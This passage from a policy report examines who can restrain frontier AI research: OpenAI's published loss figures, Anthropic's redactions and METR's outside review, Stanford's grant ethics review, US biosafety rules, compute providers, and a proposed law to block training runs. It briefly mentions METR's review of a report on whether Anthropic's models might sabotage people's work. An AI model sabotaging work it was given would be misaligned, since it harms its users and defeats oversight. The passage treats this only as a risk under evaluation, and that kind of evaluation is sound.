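Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this, and hoped companies could use perplexity to set common limits on the pace of development. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5 and an internal one that OpenAI had not released. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka praised the disclosure as "great and rare transparency" from a closed laboratory (Raschka, 2026).

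Outsiders analysed the numbers within two days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis to which Cunningham also contributed, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability its models gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

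The figures have weaknesses. OpenAI took the test text from its own code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement, and it admits that the sample was small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change may be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effect of later stages of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite almost three years of progress between them.

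Still, readers could draw their own conclusions from OpenAI's numbers, but had to trust METR's judgement about Anthropic's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who often criticises the industry, thanked OpenAI for sharing "more than Anthropic did". Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic because the two companies were deciding about different information. A competitor who sees OpenAI's falling loss learns that something worked, but not what it was. Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress and bottlenecks might show a competitor where to direct its efforts. Anthropic also gave outsiders far more access than a company normally does. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as a condition of getting any report at all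 (Mowshowitz, 2026).

But Anthropic's reason does not obviously justify withholding a plain record of results like OpenAI's. Such a record could encourage rivals, much as people learned from the horsepox news that the synthesis was possible, but by November 2026 every large developer already knew that rapid progress was possible. Unless the numbers would reveal a method, they seem more valuable to the public than to competitors.

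### Is internal review the last gatekeeper?

Employers are the only bodies that regularly stop machine learning papers for reasons other than quality or honesty. Conference committees rarely reject dangerous papers, and there is no documented case of arXiv rejecting one. Conference reviewers also struggle to single out one general method as dangerous, but a company can see how much the method improved its own models and keep it private.

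Internal review is therefore the field's remaining gatekeeper for publication, but the case that it acts as one for safety is much weaker. A biosafety committee can stop an experiment, whereas Anthropic's redactions did not slow Anthropic down. Secrecy can even make the research harder to restrain, because outsiders do not know what to object to. The forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and that the acceleration is visible only when those models are included.

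A company's refusal to publish also works only until someone else finds the same result. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained the model. About four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed similarly, along with its weights and an account of its method. That method may have differed from OpenAI's, but it gave anyone who wanted to build a reasoning model a way to do so.

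Suppose a company withholds a dangerous method, and five other developers each have a 10% chance of finding and publishing it in any six months. If they work independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, by the end of a six-month embargo and about 65% after a year. If all five adopted similar rules and each cut its chance to 2% per six months, the chance after a year that at least one publishes would be about 18%. Stricter rules at one company would not change the other five developers' chances. But an agreement among competitors to withhold research might break competition law, and it would work only if open-weight developers joined.

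To keep dangerous research secret, Google's many rivals would have to withhold it too. In August 2026 Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, said that Google's strongest released model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google was behind despite more than a year of tighter publication rules, but this does not show that the rules failed, since engineers blamed the company's neglect of coding.

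Much less is public about how Chinese developers decide what to publish. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its control over that model, as GitHub does over code once people have copied it. The developer's internal review therefore has to catch any dangers before release.

Knowledge also leaves with employees. Of the research and engineering staff who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, by Zeki's count. Confidentiality agreements can stop them from handing over documents, but they will still remember which approaches failed. An internal review can probably keep a general method from the wider public for some months, and from close competitors for less time. That delay could be worthwhile if someone used it to prepare a defence, as the software companies did before the 2025 *Science* paper on DNA screening. When the fear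 is that publishing will speed up rivals, there is no such defence to prepare, so a delay helps only if the whole field uses the extra time for safety.

### Who could check the reviewers?

Someone outside the company could compare the full evidence with what the company publishes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early trial of this. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. By November 2026, METR had gained the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

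This arrangement has already produced criticism that a company would be unlikely to publish about itself. In May, for example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR thought a staff survey in the report provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

But the company still controls the terms. In November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information it chose, and partway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free use of its models, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed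 the work.

Evaluators could also judge whether each redaction was justified. METR did not attempt this for the February report, which relied heavily on private evidence. A company could give the evaluator a reason for every redaction and let it publish how many concerned misuse, competitors, trade secrets or reputation. Readers would then know whether an independent person had accepted the safety argument. The NSABB advised that a deferral should have a clear endpoint, and each redaction could likewise have an expiry date. A detailed public list might reveal too much, however, since METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe without giving away what Anthropic wanted to hide.

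The British lawmakers who complained about Gemini asked Google to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release, and to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. A deadline is easy to check, but a company could meet it with a thin report. The proposed definition would also leave out models that a company uses only for its own research, which were central to the dispute about Anthropic's speed.

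Pachocki's proposal for a shared measure would make selective reporting harder, because a company that published a figure for every model could not easily leave out a bad one. Companies would first have to agree on the test text and on how to adjust for differences in how their models split it into tokens. Mowshowitz suggests that, until then, each company at least publish the trend across its own models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes that an outside group interview employees and managers about how much AI speeds up their work, ideally in the same way at every company. Staff may misjudge their own productivity, as earlier METR research found, so interviews would work best alongside measurements.

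All of these arrangements need the company's consent. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress should subpoena Anthropic instead, and Mowshowitz agrees that Congress should ask for the full METR report. A subpoena would remove the company's veto over who sees the evidence. It would also give politicians commercially valuable and possibly hazardous details, which they would need secure ways to store and experts to interpret. It would do little to reveal what DeepSeek or any other foreign developer keeps private.

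## Could funders or computing providers restrain machine learning?

Public funders could restrain some university research in machine learning, but they have little influence over the leading models, because companies pay for almost all of those. Suppliers of chips and computing power have more influence, since nobody can train the largest models without a great deal of both. But these suppliers see little of what their customers are studying, and researchers can run small experiments without them.

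### Who pays for the leading models?

In virology, one public agency can delay work at several universities at once, as NIH did during the 2014 funding pause, but it has no such control over company-funded work like the horsepox project.

In machine learning, company funding is the norm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025, using a list that the research group Epoch AI selects for technical advances, historical importance or citations. Companies built 87 of them (91.6%), while academic institutions built one by themselves and five jointly with companies. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Because the list covers models rather than papers, it is better evidence of who builds the leading systems than of who has the ideas behind them.

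The same report puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to Quartz. This money goes to companies, and only part of it pays for research. Still, the total is roughly 4,000 times the value of all the grants that the Stanford scheme described below covered in five years. That scheme is the best direct trial of a grant condition in AI research.

A condition on public grants would therefore miss most of the developers who matter. Suppose each of the twenty researchers in the earlier example runs an AI laboratory, and only two depend on public money. If the public funder refuses both, the chance that at least one laboratory wrongly goes ahead falls only from 97% to about 96%. Private investors could also set conditions, but a company that disliked them could look for another investor.

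### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began with a rejected grant application. Debra Satz, a philosopher at Stanford University, remarked in an email that institutional review boards (IRBs) dealt with risks to a study's participants, not to society. Under US rules, IRBs should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. The computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls in *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences) that Satz's comment gave him the idea of tying a wider review to funding.

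The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which gives grants to the university's researchers, agreed in 2020 to try an ethics and society review of grant proposals. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Applicants add a short statement to their proposal that lists the main risks to society, groups within it and the wider world, and explains how they will address them. HAI first chooses on merit the proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a panel drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology then read each one and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals together. It clears some at once and asks the other applicants to respond. HAI releases the money only when the process is complete.

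The panel could recommend against funding a project, but HAI kept the final decision. In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and three of those went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41.

The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, dual use, and who was represented in the data. When one team planned to build AI tutors for schools, panel members asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, which pupils the data would represent, and whether a system rewarded for keeping pupils engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them with diverse groups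 of pupils, and the panel approved the project.

In surveys and interviews, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Many wanted more guidance on how to think about such risks. These answers are encouraging, but only 23 of the 35 seed-grant teams answered the survey, some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, and nobody had measured researchers' attitudes beforehand. Researchers who hope for another grant also have a reason to speak well of its conditions.

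In a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US research funder, Stanford HAI (2024) and scholars who work on the ESR reported that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers. Bias was the most common risk, found in 80% of HAI's projects, followed by deliberate misuse at 61%. At NeurIPS, reviewers flagged fewer than 5% of submissions for any ethical concern in each year from 2021 to 2023. The Stanford and NeurIPS figures measure different things, since Stanford's include risks that were minor or that the researchers had already dealt with. But part of the gap probably arises because Stanford asks every applicant to look for risks, whereas a conference relies on busy reviewers to notice them.

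One project in the letter resembles the dual-use cases in biology. A team wanted to predict how toxic new chemicals would be, and realised while writing its statement that someone could use the same tool to find poisons. The team promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and to monitor how people used it, but the panel thought this was not enough. The researchers then consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They came back to the panel, which began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

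The letter urged NSF to adopt something similar. NSF already asks applicants how their work could benefit society, and the Stanford group suggested also asking about harm and adding one or two suitable reviewers to existing panels. This might take less time than setting up a separate process. The European Union already had a comparable review. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how every proposal in line for funding under the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme went through an ethics review, which independent experts carried out if a first check called for it. The review covered research in every field and was not a copy of Stanford's scheme.

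The Stanford trial shows that withholding money can make AI researchers think about misuse before they start. It is much weaker evidence that a funder could stop a determined team. No project was refused in the first year, so the trial did not test whether a refused team would have found the money elsewhere. The review also does not cover company scientists who do not apply for grants.

### Computational work under the July 2026 policy

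The US government chose not to apply its new funding ban to AI research in biology. Its July 2026 policy does not prohibit "purely computational" work, which may include developing models and software or even using them to design new biological agents. The government does not explain why, but the exemption fits the policy's definitions, which cover research "with a biological agent".

An exception applies to work involving an "entity of concern", meaning research done in a country of concern, or done elsewhere outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. Federal agencies cannot fund such work even if it is done entirely on computers.

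The policy also applies once somebody proposes to build what was designed. For example, a federally funded team can use software to design a virus that might evade a vaccine. But if the team's next proposal includes plans to build the virus, and the result could meet the definition of dangerous or "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, the usual rules apply.

The policy applies its check when work reaches the laboratory, where a danger is easier to recognise. But once a team has posted its software or design online, a privately funded laboratory could use either. Exempting designs also seems inconsistent with the policy's concern about harmful information, since some designs may themselves be hazardous.

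The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is to convene a group from several agencies to monitor advances where biology and AI meet, including purely computational research. The policy gives the group no power to stop a project. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the administration is also promoting AI in science through its Genesis Mission, whose priorities include biotechnology. A month before the policy came out, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, a requirement that would also cover privately funded buyers.

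### What computing providers control

Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips, sometimes for more than 100 days. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, a powerful AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the total. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

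These suppliers therefore meet the first condition for an effective gatekeeper, control of something researchers need, at least for the largest training runs. They do badly on the second, seeing the work in time. TSMC has the most control but knows the least about the research, because it makes chips long before anyone decides what to train on them. A cloud company, which rents out computers in its data centres, can tell who is paying, how many chips they are using and for how long, so it can notice a huge training run while it is still going on. But it can't tell from this whether the customer is building a better translator or a model that can find software flaws, and customers with trade secrets have a strong reason not to disclose it.

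Suppliers can refuse customers, and governments can require them to. US export controls, for example, restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. These rules depend mainly on the chip, the buyer and the destination, so a company that can lawfully buy the chips can generally use them for any research. The controls can slow a whole country's developers, but they are poorly suited to stopping a single dangerous project.

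Researchers who are refused computing can easily find it elsewhere, except for the largest training runs. If one cloud company had refused the graduates who reproduced GPT-2, they could have gone to another. Many experiments need only a few chips that a university already owns. Small models are also catching up with some large ones. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from a non-profit institute, gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. A limit on very large training runs would not restrict papers that describe how to get better results with less computing.

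Finally, a computing provider has little reason of its own to refuse a customer whose research is dangerous, since it earns money from every run. Google has a further conflict of interest because it also builds leading models, so it would have to judge its competitors' research or its own. Instead of judging research themselves, providers could more usefully report very large training runs to a public body with the expertise to ask what the runs were for and the authority to stop them.

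### Government power to block training

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving a public body that authority. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for companies that develop the most advanced models. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also limit how fast companies could use each new model to build the next, and control the overall pace of development.

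Under the testing rules, government agencies or licensed third parties would examine models for dangers such as biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The government could then block a model's release or even an internal training run, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, by the technology commentator Parekh (2026). Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process so that its decisions are not arbitrary or secret. Parekh likens the result to a licence to train.

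In September Amodei suggested two ways to control the pace. The government could cap the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could block models that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards. He now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward companies for making models safer. A cap would be easier to enforce from outside, since cloud companies can already measure computing power. Thresholds require tests of the models themselves, which are only possible once the models exist. To block a training run in advance, an agency would have to predict what the run would produce, much as a funder has to predict the result of an experiment.

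People who develop a method can still use it if an editor or employer refuses to publish it. But if an agency blocks a training run, the model does not exist, so nobody can release it, steal it or use it in secret to speed up research. An agency that controls only large training runs, however, could not stop a researcher from testing an idea on a small model and posting the paper on arXiv. The next company allowed to train a large model could then use the idea.

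Amodei argues that only a law can bind every company, and Anthropic's conduct illustrates why. He wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, but Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and make the model's behaviour more reliable. Amodei called this a substantial sacrifice when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He opposes a complete halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

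David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would gain from rules their smaller competitors could not afford to follow. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his complaint that the plan would not work for the many small models businesses adapt for their own use. Safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

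The objection about cost is weaker if the law covers only the few companies at the frontier, as Amodei intends. It could become stronger again if the rules apply at a fixed level of capability, because smaller developers will reach that level as training gets cheaper, and the government will then have to exempt them or make them pay for the same tests.

Sacks argued in September that AI developers should be disciplined by product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, rather than by an approval system (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under liability, the government doesn't have to predict which models are dangerous. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Amodei wants liability to continue alongside regulation.

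Others distrust Anthropic. Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observing that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and asking whether the industry should police itself. The November proposal partly answers this by giving the decision to a public agency, but Anthropic could still gain if it helped to write thresholds that suited its models.

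An American agency could not block training in China either, where developers produced 30 of 2025's notable models. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own call for shared limits on the same day as Amodei's, but did not say who would enforce them. By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen could point to no new laws. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill for the Congress that meets in January, but it would need the signature of the president, whom Sacks advises.
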